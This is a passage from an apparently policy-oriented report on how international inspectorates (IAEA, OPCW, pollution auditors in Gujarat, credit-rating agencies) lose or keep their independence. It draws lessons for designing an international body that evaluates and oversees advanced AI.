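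States want loans and listings but not inspections, so a government with a seat on an inspectorate's board would use it to get fewer visits. It would also run less risk of exposure, because anyone can look up the World Bank's loans or the experts' advice to UNESCO, while a decision to skip a site or to omit a sentence from a confidential report may leave no public record. The studies support the claim that members use seats for their own benefit, but because of these differences they give no reliable estimate of how far an inspectorate would yield to its members.

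### Who gets the jobs

The UN Charter puts competence and integrity first in hiring, with due regard to geographical spread. Between 1947 and 2007, about 80 of the most senior posts in the UN Secretariat, as listed in the UN's yearbooks, went disproportionately to small, rich democracies. Relative to population, the most overrepresented countries were Finland, Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and Ireland. Western Europe and its offshoots, such as Australia and the United States, fell from 18 to 13 per cent of the world's population between 1965 and 2005, but their share of senior posts rose from 41 to 45 per cent. Among the measures of national influence, investment in diplomacy predicted who got the posts most reliably, ahead of military spending and the size of the economy.

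The largest powers concentrate on particular departments. Global Observatory's *Why Race and Gender Matter in National Monopolies at the UN* (2024) describes peacekeeping as historically a French monopoly, political affairs as an American one, counter-terrorism as a Russian one, and humanitarian affairs as reserved for Britain. Across 25 UN agencies between 1996 and 2022, countries had more staff in an agency when one of their nationals led it, which suggests that a top appointment helps a country gain others.

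A senior post shows that a country has influence over appointments, but not that the official then works for that country. Such loyalty is hard to measure, and staff may also favour a powerful state that has given them no instructions. Richard Clark and Lindsay Dolan looked for this second effect in *Pleasing the Principal* (2021), which studies the policy reforms that the World Bank demands in return for loans. Countries that voted with the United States in the UN General Assembly had to carry out fewer reforms, in fewer and less sensitive areas. Clark and Dolan found no evidence that these countries had asked Washington to intervene for them. They think that the Bank's staff, consciously or not, design programmes that the United States will like.

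This resembles the "shading" in the model by Malis and colleagues, in which staff adjust their proposals to get them approved. It also complicates Stone's theory that powerful states save their influence for important cases. American aid to council members rose mainly in busy years, which fits this theory, but the tilt that Clark and Dolan found appears throughout ordinary lending. Governments may intervene in a crisis, while staff anticipate their wishes the rest of the time. A ban on taking instructions would do little about anticipation, because it happens without instructions.

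### Judges who want a second term

Courts are useful to study because some of them publish how each judge voted. The International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states, has 15 judges who serve nine-year terms and can stand for re-election. In *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?* (2005), Eric Posner and Miguel de Figueiredo found that judges voted for their own country about 90 per cent of the time when it was a party to the case. In other cases, judges tended to favour countries about as rich as their own, and there was weaker evidence that they favoured countries with a similar political system.

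The home-country figure does not show why judges vote for their own countries. They may want another term, share their government's view of the law, or feel patriotic. A country without a judge on the bench can also appoint one for its case, and it is unlikely to choose a hostile one.

Erik Voeten studied dissenting votes at the European Court of Human Rights in *The Impartiality of International Judges* (2008) and found less bias. He saw no sign that judges systematically favoured their countries' allies or countries culturally similar to their own. Judges differed mostly in how willing they were to overrule governments in general, and those from formerly socialist countries were harder on their own governments. But he did find modest evidence that judges with insecure careers were more likely to side with their government when it was a party, as principal-agent theory predicts. The court's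 judges then served renewable six-year terms, but since 2010 they have served a single nine-year term.

Jeffrey Dunoff and Mark Pollack argue in *The Judicial Trilemma* (2017) that reforms like this involve a trade-off. States want international judges to be independent, accountable and transparent, but Dunoff and Pollack think a court can have at most two of these in full. Accountability in practice means that states can decline to reappoint judges, and transparency means that outsiders can see how each judge voted. A government that can see a judge's votes and block a second term can punish the judge for voting against it. To protect judges, a court's founders have to hide the votes or rule out second terms.

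| Court | Can judges serve again? | Are individual votes public? | What gives way |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Court of Justice | Yes | Yes | Independence |
| European Court of Human Rights since 2010 | No | Yes | Accountability |
| Court of Justice of the European Union | Yes | No | Transparency |

An AI body would face the same choice with its inspectors and evaluators. Suppose three evaluators decide by majority whether a model is too dangerous to release, and the developer's home state has a say in their reappointment. If they sign their opinions, the state knows whose reappointment to oppose, whereas with a single unsigned opinion it can only guess, unless the vote was unanimous or the evaluators leak. An unsigned opinion would also make it harder for outsiders to notice that one evaluator always sides with the same company. A single long term removes the pressure of reappointment,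 but it leaves states with a bad evaluator for years, and evaluators will need another job afterwards, which could easily be with one of the AI companies.

### Who decides what the money is for

Erin Graham studies funding rules, which attract less attention than voting rules. *Money and Multilateralism* (2015) distinguishes compulsory contributions from voluntary ones, and voluntary money that the organisation can spend freely from money that donors have earmarked. When members pay compulsory dues into a common pot, their assembly decides how to spend it. An earmarked contribution is closer to a contract between one donor and the staff, and the other members have little say in it. Graham's book *Transforming International Institutions* (2023) traces how changes to the UN's funding rules that looked minor at the time gradually moved decisions away from its assemblies in this way.

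A hypothetical AI body has a budget of 100 million dollars, of which 18 million comes from dues, 10 million from donations without conditions and 72 million from earmarked donations. Its assembly votes to make tests for models that escape human control the first priority. If the donors have reserved their 72 million for tests on biological and cyber weapons, the vote governs only the other 28 million. The donors thus determine which dangers the body has the money to test for, without winning a vote or influencing any finding.

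Earmarking has advantages too. A government may contribute more when it can tell its taxpayers what they are buying, and a donor that distrusts the management can still support a programme that works. But the extra control seems to have drawbacks. Mirko Heinzel, Ben Cormier and Bernhard Reinsberg found in *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations* (2023) that earmarked projects at the World Bank were more expensive to supervise and performed worse. They attribute this to the extra reporting that donors demand.

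The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, depends unusually heavily on earmarked money. Critics have accused it of letting industry influence its pandemic advisers, but donors influence it more routinely through its budget. Compulsory dues cover less than a fifth of the budget. Most of the rest comes from voluntary contributions, and in 2020–21 donors earmarked about 88 per cent of these contributions for particular programmes or places. WHO's members agreed in 2022 to raise dues in steps until they cover half of the core budget, by 2030–31 at the latest. They approved the second increase, of 20 per cent, in May 2025.

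By then the United States, the largest government donor, was leaving WHO. It had given the organisation about 1.3 billion dollars in 2022–23. President Trump ordered the withdrawal in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. WHO's members cut the planned budget for 2026–27 from 5.3 to 4.2 billion dollars, and in November 2025 the organisation expected to lose nearly a quarter of its staff by the middle of 2026. Several other governments were reducing their aid at the same time, so the American withdrawal does not account for all of these cuts.

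WHO kept its legal powers throughout, so this is hollowing-out and not capture. Compulsory dues prevent a member from choosing which programmes its money supports, but they do not prevent it from leaving without paying. The United States left owing about 260 million dollars in dues for 2024 and 2025, according to WHO, which had no practical way to collect them.

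## Experiments on who chooses and pays the inspector

The studies of Security Council seats relied on comparisons from ordinary politics because nobody can assign seats at random. Researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat were able to assign inspectors at random. Experiments like this one give cleaner evidence on two of the levers, appointments and money, though the party that hires is usually a company or a litigant, not a government.

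### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996, Gujarat's High Court ordered the more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gas, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. The rules included safeguards that the drafters of an AI charter might well copy. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for filing false reports.

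These safeguards did not produce honest audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (480 dollars) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were evidently skipping measurements. The regulator thought the audit reports were useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them.

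Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A lottery placed 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 stayed under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
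3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old rules. The auditors of these plants did not expect the checks. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

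| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Excess of passes in auditors' reports over back-checks, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |
| Smoke-particle readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Smoke-particle readings just under the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for smoke particles, while back-checks found 59 per cent above it. The auditors seem to have invented narrow passes, which are readings between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, perhaps because such readings attract little attention and inventing them avoids the cost of measuring. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, but auditors still reported too many narrow passes.

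About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at the others. Water pollution accounted for most of the difference, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The 0.21 figure depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

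The improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, probably because the regulator seldom punished small violations. It threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70 per cent of cases where its own inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest reports changed a plant's behaviour when it had reason to fear the consequences. If an AI evaluator's findings had no consequences, it might report honestly without bringing about any improvement.

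### Which part of the package worked

The sample was too small to test the four parts separately, so the trial supports only the package as a whole. Duflo and colleagues doubt that the parts would work alone. If auditors received a fixed fee from a pool but plants still chose them, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. An assigned auditor whom nobody checked could take both the higher fee and a bribe. Back-checks alone would be a weak incentive as long as auditors wanted plants to rehire them. The old three-year limit illustrates the problem, since a plant that had to change auditors could choose another lenient one.

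Some of the evidence helps to narrow down the explanation. In 2010, 15 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself, reports for assigned plants were 18 percentage points less likely to show a pass. The new rules therefore did more than attract better auditors. (A stricter comparison, which also used the back-checks, pointed the same way but was less precise.)

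Paying auditors for accuracy probably helped too. Reported pollution at the plants under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, just when the bonuses began. But the researchers introduced the bonuses for every auditor in the scheme at once, so they had no randomly chosen comparison group without bonuses. There is also tentative evidence that auditors became more accurate at plants under the old rules after an unexpected back-check.

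The trial lasted only two years. Duflo and colleagues warn that the effect might fade if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

### Who pays for a credit rating

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Until 1974, Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged the investors who used its ratings. It then began charging issuers, the companies that sell the bonds and want high ratings. Its rival Moody's already charged issuers, so *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) could compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bond before and after the switch.

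While investors were paying S&P, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After S&P switched to charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. A change in the economy is not a good explanation, because it would probably have affected both agencies' view of the same bond. Jiang and colleagues found higher ratings only for bonds that promised larger fees or had lower credit quality, where the conflict of interest was greater. If ratings had risen because issuers shared more good news with an agency they were paying, the increase should have been fairly widespread. The comparison does not by itself show which ratings were more accurate, and it covers one switch by one agency.

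Payers other than the inspected company can also want a favourable result. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) studied Egan-Jones, a rating agency paid by investors, and found that it tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Financial rules often require investors to hold more capital against low-rated bonds, so an investor may want a risky, high-yielding bond to have a safe rating.

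An inspector's owners may also influence its judgements. Two shareholders together owned about 23.5 per cent of Moody's between 2001 and 2010. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) found that Moody's gave more favourable ratings than S&P did to important companies in which these shareholders had invested. The nearest equivalent in an AI body would be a member state that helps govern the evaluator and is home to a large AI developer.

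### Bias without corruption

The Gujarat auditors must often have known that their numbers were false. An evaluator can also favour a client while trying to be fair. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues tested this in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files, telling some that the prosecution had hired them and others that the defence had. The experts then used two standard instruments to score how dangerous each offender was.

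Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution rated the offenders as more dangerous than those who thought they were working for the defence, though apparently neither group meant to help its side. In UVA Health's *Bias in the Courtroom*, Murrie said he was disappointed that clinicians had not shown "the objectivity we're all aspiring to". The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* reports that the gap between the two groups was much larger on the more subjective instrument. The World Heritage Committee's leniency towards cultural sites followed the same pattern.

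In real trials, lawyers can pick experts who already agree with them, so bias in court records may reflect that choice rather than the effect of being hired. Murrie and colleagues assigned each expert a side to believe they were working for, and the bias still appeared. Choosing AI evaluators by lottery may therefore not be enough to prevent bias if they still think of the developer as their client. It would probably help more if the oversight body also hired and briefed them.

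Later experiments have had mixed results. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) gave 159 psychologists and psychology students an ambiguous case of alleged child abuse. Each participant read a letter from either the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. The three groups did not differ significantly in how credible they rated the allegation. But those working for the defence put more weight on evidence against the allegation than those working for the victim's lawyer, although the difference was small and only just statistically significant. Having half of the participants compare rival explanations in a structured table did not reduce this bias. Otzipka and Volbert also describe two earlier sets of experiments that used the same letters, only one of which produced the bias.

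The senders argued their own case in the letters, so participants may have been responding to one-sided information as much as to who employed them. AI evaluators could face both influences if the developer that hires them also explains to them how its model works.

### How far this carries over to AI

Together, these studies make a reasonable case for an AI body that assigns evaluators by lottery and pays them from a common pool. The conflict of interest is widespread; shipowners, for example, pay the classification societies that certify their ships. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that fees that do not depend on the result are not enough, because an auditor may still worry about future work or access. It suggests that insurers, a regulator's fund or an industry levy could pay instead, but recommends none of these because the evidence on them is so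 limited. Insurers have reason to want accurate risk estimates, but if the rules let them hold less capital against a developer with a good safety rating, they would face the same temptation as Egan-Jones's customers.

AI has far fewer companies to inspect than Gujarat had factories. Suppose there are six large developers and four evaluation teams, and a lottery assigns one team to each developer every year. If the body re-tests a fifth of the evaluations, as in Gujarat, it will do about one re-test a year, and each team will face one roughly every three years. A team's pay for accuracy would then depend mostly on luck. The body could instead re-test all six models every year, which would be expensive but probably manageable with so few.

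The teams and developers would also get to know each other, since any given team would have about a three in four chance of testing a particular developer at least once in five years. A team could not get more assignments by being lenient, but its members might get jobs with the developer that way. *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (Mählmann 2011) found that companies with longer relationships with a rating agency had better ratings but did not default less often. However, frequent rotation would give evaluators less time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor has a lot to learn about each client.

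Qualified people are also scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on independent safety evaluation of the most advanced models, and many experts own shares in the companies. They want lead auditors to hold no direct stake in the company they audit. In the Gujarat trial, the people who repeated the auditors' tests came from colleges that never audited the plants in the trial. With so few AI evaluators, the person who repeats a test may well be a former colleague of the person who first ran it.

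The largest difference is probably how easily someone can check a finding. The Gujarat back-checkers measured the same pollutant at the same outlet with the same method, so a large, systematic gap pointed to a false report. In AI testing, according to Brundage and colleagues, small differences in the set-up, model version or even the timing of requests can change results substantially. Two honest teams might therefore get different results, and a body that cut one team's pay for this would be punishing it for a chance difference. The body could reduce this problem by keeping a frozen copy of the model and full records of each test. Compute oversight is closer to the Gujarat case, because a second inspector can count the same chips.

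There seems to be no randomised trial of how to choose or pay AI evaluators. The closest recent work is on AI models that audit other AI models. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes a way to grade the independence of such auditors and tests it in a numerical study, which cannot show how companies would respond. In *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), researchers had several AI models audit the same targets. Two of the auditors, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.5, produced very different estimates of how often DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model, complied with harmful requests. A developer that could choose its automated auditor might therefore get a better result without paying or pressuring anyone. The researchers suggest piloting such studies with several auditor models. An oversight body could also require results from all of them, which would be much harder with human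 experts, who are scarce.

The researchers in Gujarat also had advantages that an international body would lack. They ran the lottery and raised the money themselves, and a court order backed the audits. Even so, roughly three plants in ten submitted no audit in a given year. In an international body, member states would probably control both the lottery and the pool of money. If Northland supplied 60 per cent of the pool, evaluators would depend on Northland's government for their fees instead of its companies. A compulsory levy on all large developers, at a rate fixed in the treaty, would weaken that dependence, provided governments collected it and passed it on.

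## Case histories of weapons inspection bodies

A court order backed the pollution auditors in Gujarat, and the regulator could cut off a polluter's electricity. Weapons inspectors, by contrast, depend on the inspected state to let them in and on other governments to act on what they find. Their work is closer to compute oversight than lending or pollution control is because, like compute overseers, they count dangerous equipment and material at sites that governments want to keep private.

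Inspections can fail because of poor access or weak enforcement, as well as the lack of independence that critics often blame. Access fails when a state lets inspectors see little, even though they report honestly on what they see. Enforcement fails when inspectors see enough and report it accurately, but governments ignore the report. Independence fails when someone distorts the findings, misuses the inspections or removes the inspectors.

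### Who controls the International Atomic Energy Agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes civilian nuclear power and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. A 1946 American plan would have gone much further by putting dangerous nuclear materials under international ownership.

A Board of Governors with 35 member states runs the IAEA. Under the agency's statute, the outgoing board designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, then adds the most advanced member from any of eight world regions not represented among those ten. In practice, the board designates 13 members, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024). The full membership elects the other 22 for two-year terms, and they cannot stand for immediate re-election. Designated members serve one-year terms, but the board can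 choose them again every year and usually does.

This arrangement was controversial from the start. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) describes how India warned in 1956 that a few industrial countries would dominate the board and create "a colonial situation". Belgium, then a leading uranium producer, replied that there would be no agency without the producers. By about 1969 the United States was describing the designated states as "11 de facto permanent members". In 1961 the members agreed to add two elected seats to better represent Latin America, Africa and the Middle East, but then once again elected no African country. Ghana and Tunisia attended as observers without a vote. The members approved another expansion in 1999, but it was still not in force in 2026 because amendments need ratification by two thirds of the members.

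The 13 designated states cannot dictate decisions, because no state has a veto, most questions need only a simple majority of those voting, and the other 22 members can outvote them. A permanent seat probably matters more for the experience and information it brings than for the vote. Political considerations can also override the technical criterion. In 1977 the board gave Africa's designated seat to Egypt instead of South Africa because of apartheid, although South Africa's nuclear industry was more advanced.

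The board appoints the Director General for four years, by a two-thirds majority and with the approval of the full membership. The statute does not limit the number of terms. It puts the Director General "under the authority of and subject to the control of" the board, but also forbids him and his staff to seek or receive instructions from outside the agency. These rules formally protect the Director General from any single government, but much less from the members acting together.

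The budget also needs two thirds of the votes, so 12 of the 35 board members can block it. Members pay compulsory dues on a scale based on the UN's, and a member that falls two years behind loses its vote. The United States pays roughly a quarter of the total. From the mid-1980s until 2003, members mostly refused to let the budget grow faster than inflation, although the inspectors had more and more nuclear material to check. This was a mild form of hollowing-out that did not require any member to challenge a finding.

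### What inspectors may see

The IAEA's statute gives inspectors "access at all times to all places and data", but only for the agency's own projects and for arrangements that states have asked it to inspect. Most inspection rights come from separate agreements, and the agreements that states have accepted differ widely.

| Agreement | Which states accept it | What inspectors can see |
|---|---|---|
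| Comprehensive safeguards | States that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without nuclear weapons, which the treaty obliges to accept it | Declared nuclear material and the sites that hold it; other places through a special inspection |
| Additional protocol | Any state that chooses to | More records, and short-notice visits to other places |
| Voluntary offer | The five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises | Civilian sites that the state offers |
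| Agreement on particular items | India, Israel and Pakistan | The sites or material named in the agreement |

The states with the most dangerous material have the most say over what inspectors see. If an AI body followed this pattern, the United States and China would choose which of their data centres to open to inspectors.

States can also influence who inspects them by objecting to individual inspectors. In September 2023 Iran barred several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors, about a third of the core group working in Iran, according to Director General Rafael Grossi. Iran's safeguards agreement gave it the right to do so.

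### Iraq and North Korea

Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites and found nothing wrong. Iraq was meanwhile running a secret weapons programme, partly in other buildings at one of those sites. After Iraq's defeat, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere. In June 1991, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots while inspectors were photographing lorries loaded with uranium-enrichment equipment. In September, Iraqi forces held an inspection team in a Baghdad car park for four days because the team would not give up documents about the programme.

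The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) missed Iraq's nuclear weapons programme, then uncovered it within months once it had greater access, foreign intelligence and the threat of renewed war against Iraq behind it. Its formal independence had not changed, so it had failed earlier mainly because it lacked access. That failure led to the additional protocol, which IAEA members approved in 1997 but which binds only states that accept it.

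In North Korea the IAEA detected a false declaration with much less access. The government said in 1992 that it had separated plutonium only once, producing about 90 grams. Samples from the plant pointed to several rounds of separation, so there was probably more plutonium than North Korea had declared. American satellite photographs also showed what looked like two hidden waste stores. In February 1993 Hans Blix, the agency's Director General, demanded a special inspection of both, and the board supported him. North Korea responded in March by announcing that it would leave the NPT.

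The board found North Korea in breach of its obligations and reported it to the Security Council, which asked for cooperation in May but imposed no penalty. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June after talks with the United States, but left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Its leverage was the threat to leave, which the treaty allowed on three months' notice. Access and enforcement failed, but the agency remained independent. Using American photographs exposed it to the charge that it was working for Washington, but its own samples had produced the first evidence.

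In 2003, the agency's findings on Iraq were unwelcome to the United States, its largest contributor. On 7 March, Mohamed ElBaradei, Blix's successor, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. He also said that documents about Iraqi uranium purchases from Niger were not authentic. The United States invaded less than two weeks later, and its own search afterwards confirmed that Iraq had not restarted the programme.

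Washington then opposed a third term for ElBaradei. Reappointment required a two-thirds majority of the board, so twelve votes could have blocked it, but the United States could not find them and gave up in June 2005. Since the rule favored Washington, ElBaradei owed his reappointment to the other members' unwillingness to punish him.

### Iran since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance because it had failed to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day and the United States soon joined in, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency.

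In November 2025 the IAEA (2025) told its board that inspectors were back at many of Iran's undamaged facilities. They still could not enter the bombed enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz. An agreement to resume full inspections had stalled after Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of UN sanctions, according to Qazinform's *IAEA urges wider access in Iran as Tehran rejects new resolution*. A second war began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes, and the agency has since regained very little access. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reported in November that inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant in September but no other facility.

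The International Atomic Energy Agency does not know what has happened to 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. It does not even know the exact location of Iran's fourth declared enrichment plant, at Isfahan, according to *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), a joint statement by France, Germany, Britain and the United States.

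In November the agency suggested that Iran take "incremental steps" towards readmitting inspectors. On 15 November Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, refused to open the damaged sites until the war had ended for good and Iran's conditions were met. He suspected that the agency wanted to find out how well American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported that the four Western powers accused Iran of "stonewalling" four days later. On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that the agency could not demand inspections of sites under attack while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

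Iran argues that the war has made inspection impossible. Najafi (2026), in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, cites treaty law on impossibility and changed circumstances, and points out that the agency withdrew its own inspectors for safety reasons. The Western powers reply that, according to the agency, no technical or safety reason now prevents a return. Iran's argument is more persuasive about visits to bombed halls than about paperwork, since Iran could report on its uranium without letting anyone in. But a report that gave the uranium's location might help someone bomb it. A state may refuse access even to an inspectorate known to be independent if it fears that outsiders will use the findings to choose targets, and governments could have the same fear about data centres.

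Enforcement has failed too. The statute says that the board "shall report" non-compliance to the Security Council, but the board put off the report three times, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026). The Western powers defend the delay as patience. The board finally voted for the report on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions. Russia and China voted against it, and since both have a veto in the Security Council, sanctions are unlikely. A similar report in 2006 led to a series of sanctions, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Relations between the major powers have changed since then, and an independent inspectorate could do nothing about that. Brundage writes in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* that hardly anyone doubted the agency's main conclusions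 about Iran, but the country was bombed anyway.

### Has the IAEA's independence failed in Iran?

The agency's reports offer limited support for Iran's claim that they are politically influenced. Grossi has said that inspectors cannot rule out that Iran diverted its uranium, but he has not said that it did. He also told the Security Council in October that the agency had seen no attempt to repair the damaged facilities, which does little to support the case for bombing them again.

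Iran has a better argument about the strikes. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency condemned Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor within days in June 1981, but it has not condemned the strikes on Iran. In September 2025 Iran withdrew a draft resolution against attacks on nuclear sites. Western diplomats told the Associated Press that the United States had raised the possibility of cutting its funding for the agency if members adopted it. The United States had withheld its dues before, in 1982, when it walked out after members rejected the credentials of Israel's delegation. It returned the next year, once the agency had confirmed that Israel was still a full member. In both cases, the pressure was on member states' decisions, not on inspectors' measurements. That distinction may not reassure Iran, which sees the member states and the inspectors as a single agency.

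Grossi's candidacy for UN Secretary-General raises a different problem, because the post requires nine of the Security Council's 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. In November he said the choice was in the hands of the council's members, according to ABC Color's *Grossi se muestra aún "optimista" de poder ser elegido secretario general* (2026). He was then second to Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica in the informal ballots. When asked about independence in October, he said keeping it was the essence of leading any international organisation, according to MK.ru's *Глава МАГАТЭ рассказал о принципах своей работы в случае избрания в ООН* (2026).

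The Director General needs the consent of the United States, which bombed Iran, and of Russia and China, which opposed the September resolution, so it is hard to say which way his candidacy would push him. There is no good evidence that it has changed a report. Still, the ban on outside instructions does not prevent a Director General's hopes for another job from influencing his work. An AI body could close this gap by barring its head from seeking posts that member states control, both during the term and for some years afterwards.

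### The removal of José Bustani

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the destruction of chemical weapons and inspects chemical plants in its 193 member states. A conference of all members elects a 41-member Executive Council and appoints the Director-General. The Director-General serves a four-year term, renewable once, and may not take instructions from any government.

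José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the first Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). In 2000 the members unanimously gave him a second term, to run until May 2005. Early in 2002 the United States asked him to resign, accusing him of mismanaging the organisation's money, demoralising the staff and taking initiatives beyond his mandate. Bustani believed the real reason was his effort to persuade Iraq to join the chemical weapons treaty. Joining would have brought his inspectors into Iraq and might have weakened the case for war.

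He refused to resign. In March 2002, an American motion of no confidence got only 17 votes in the Executive Council, well short of the two thirds it needed. The United States then called a special session of all the members. It was due to pay 22 per cent of the annual budget of about 60 million euros, or some 13 million, and threatened to withhold its share if he stayed. On 22 April the members dismissed him by 48 votes to seven, with 43 abstentions.

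Removing Bustani required two thirds of the members "present and voting", which excludes abstentions. His opponents had 87 per cent of the 55 votes counted, but only 49 per cent of the states that took part and about a third of the membership. He would have kept his post if the rule had required two thirds of all members. Abstaining allowed 43 states to avoid both defending him and offending the United States.

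The American government argued in its defence that the members had appointed him and must be able to remove someone who ran the organisation badly. The organisation did have a financial problem and had cut back its inspections, but members' late payments, including American ones, had contributed to the shortage. Because a state can cause a budget crisis and then cite it as mismanagement, founders would be wise to have an independent auditor establish the facts before any vote on a dismissal.

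Bustani complained to the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. In July 2003 the tribunal ruled that his dismissal was unlawful. It held that a fixed term protects the independence of an organisation's head, and that members cannot end it whenever they like. They could do so for grave misconduct, but only after the head had a chance to present a defence before an impartial body. The tribunal awarded Bustani his pay for the rest of the term and 50,000 euros in damages.

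The ruling upheld Bustani's fixed term, but it came 15 months after the vote to remove him. By then a successor had been in office for a year, and Bustani did not return. The pressure had come through money and appointments. A rule that keeps the head in office until a tribunal has decided would have protected him better, though it would also have protected an incompetent head.

### Challenge inspections and the 2018 vote

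On paper, the chemical weapons treaty gives inspectors more authority than the IAEA has in most countries. Wasil and colleagues note that any member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, and that state cannot refuse. The Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which takes the votes of three quarters of all its members, or 31 of 41. An accused state would therefore need at least 30 other members to side with it.

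No member has ever asked for one. The override rule cannot be the reason, since it strongly favours the accuser. Analysts usually point to the accuser's own position:

- It must accuse another state openly and may have to reveal how it obtained its evidence.
- The accused can demand an inspection in return.
- The inspected state has up to 108 hours to provide access within the site's perimeter and may cover sensitive equipment, so an inspection could find nothing and seem to clear a guilty state.

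The United States has publicly accused several members of breaking the treaty but has never requested an inspection of them. The power to inspect at a member's request has weakened through disuse, through no fault of the organisation's staff. Routine inspections continue because the staff schedule them and no state has to accuse another. An AI inspectorate would avoid much of this problem if its staff could start surprise inspections themselves or choose sites by lottery.

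Voting also gave the OPCW the power to identify who had used chemical weapons. From 2015 a joint team of the UN and the OPCW had done this in Syria, and it blamed the Syrian government for several attacks. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the team's renewal in the Security Council in November 2017. After that, and until the vote, the OPCW could establish that someone had used a chemical weapon but could not say who.

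Britain called a special session of the OPCW's members in June 2018, a few months after a nerve-agent attack in Salisbury, England. They voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify those responsible for chemical attacks. Russia argued that only the Security Council could assign blame and that the change required a treaty amendment, which a single opposing vote can defeat. Supporters answered that identifying culprits was part of the OPCW's existing duty to uphold the treaty. In April 2020 the team set up to do this concluded that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks in March 2017. A year later the members suspended Syria's voting rights.

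Majority voting let the organisation's members remove Bustani and also get around Russia's veto. It makes a body less vulnerable to one hostile member but more vulnerable to a coalition. Founders could require an ordinary two-thirds vote to approve new investigations and a much higher threshold to remove the people who run them.

### Spies among the inspectors in Iraq

The Security Council created the United Nations Special Commission in April 1991 to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. The commission had few employees of its own. Governments lent it most of its inspectors and kept paying their salaries. The United States supplied a U-2 spy plane with its crew, and Germany supplied helicopters.

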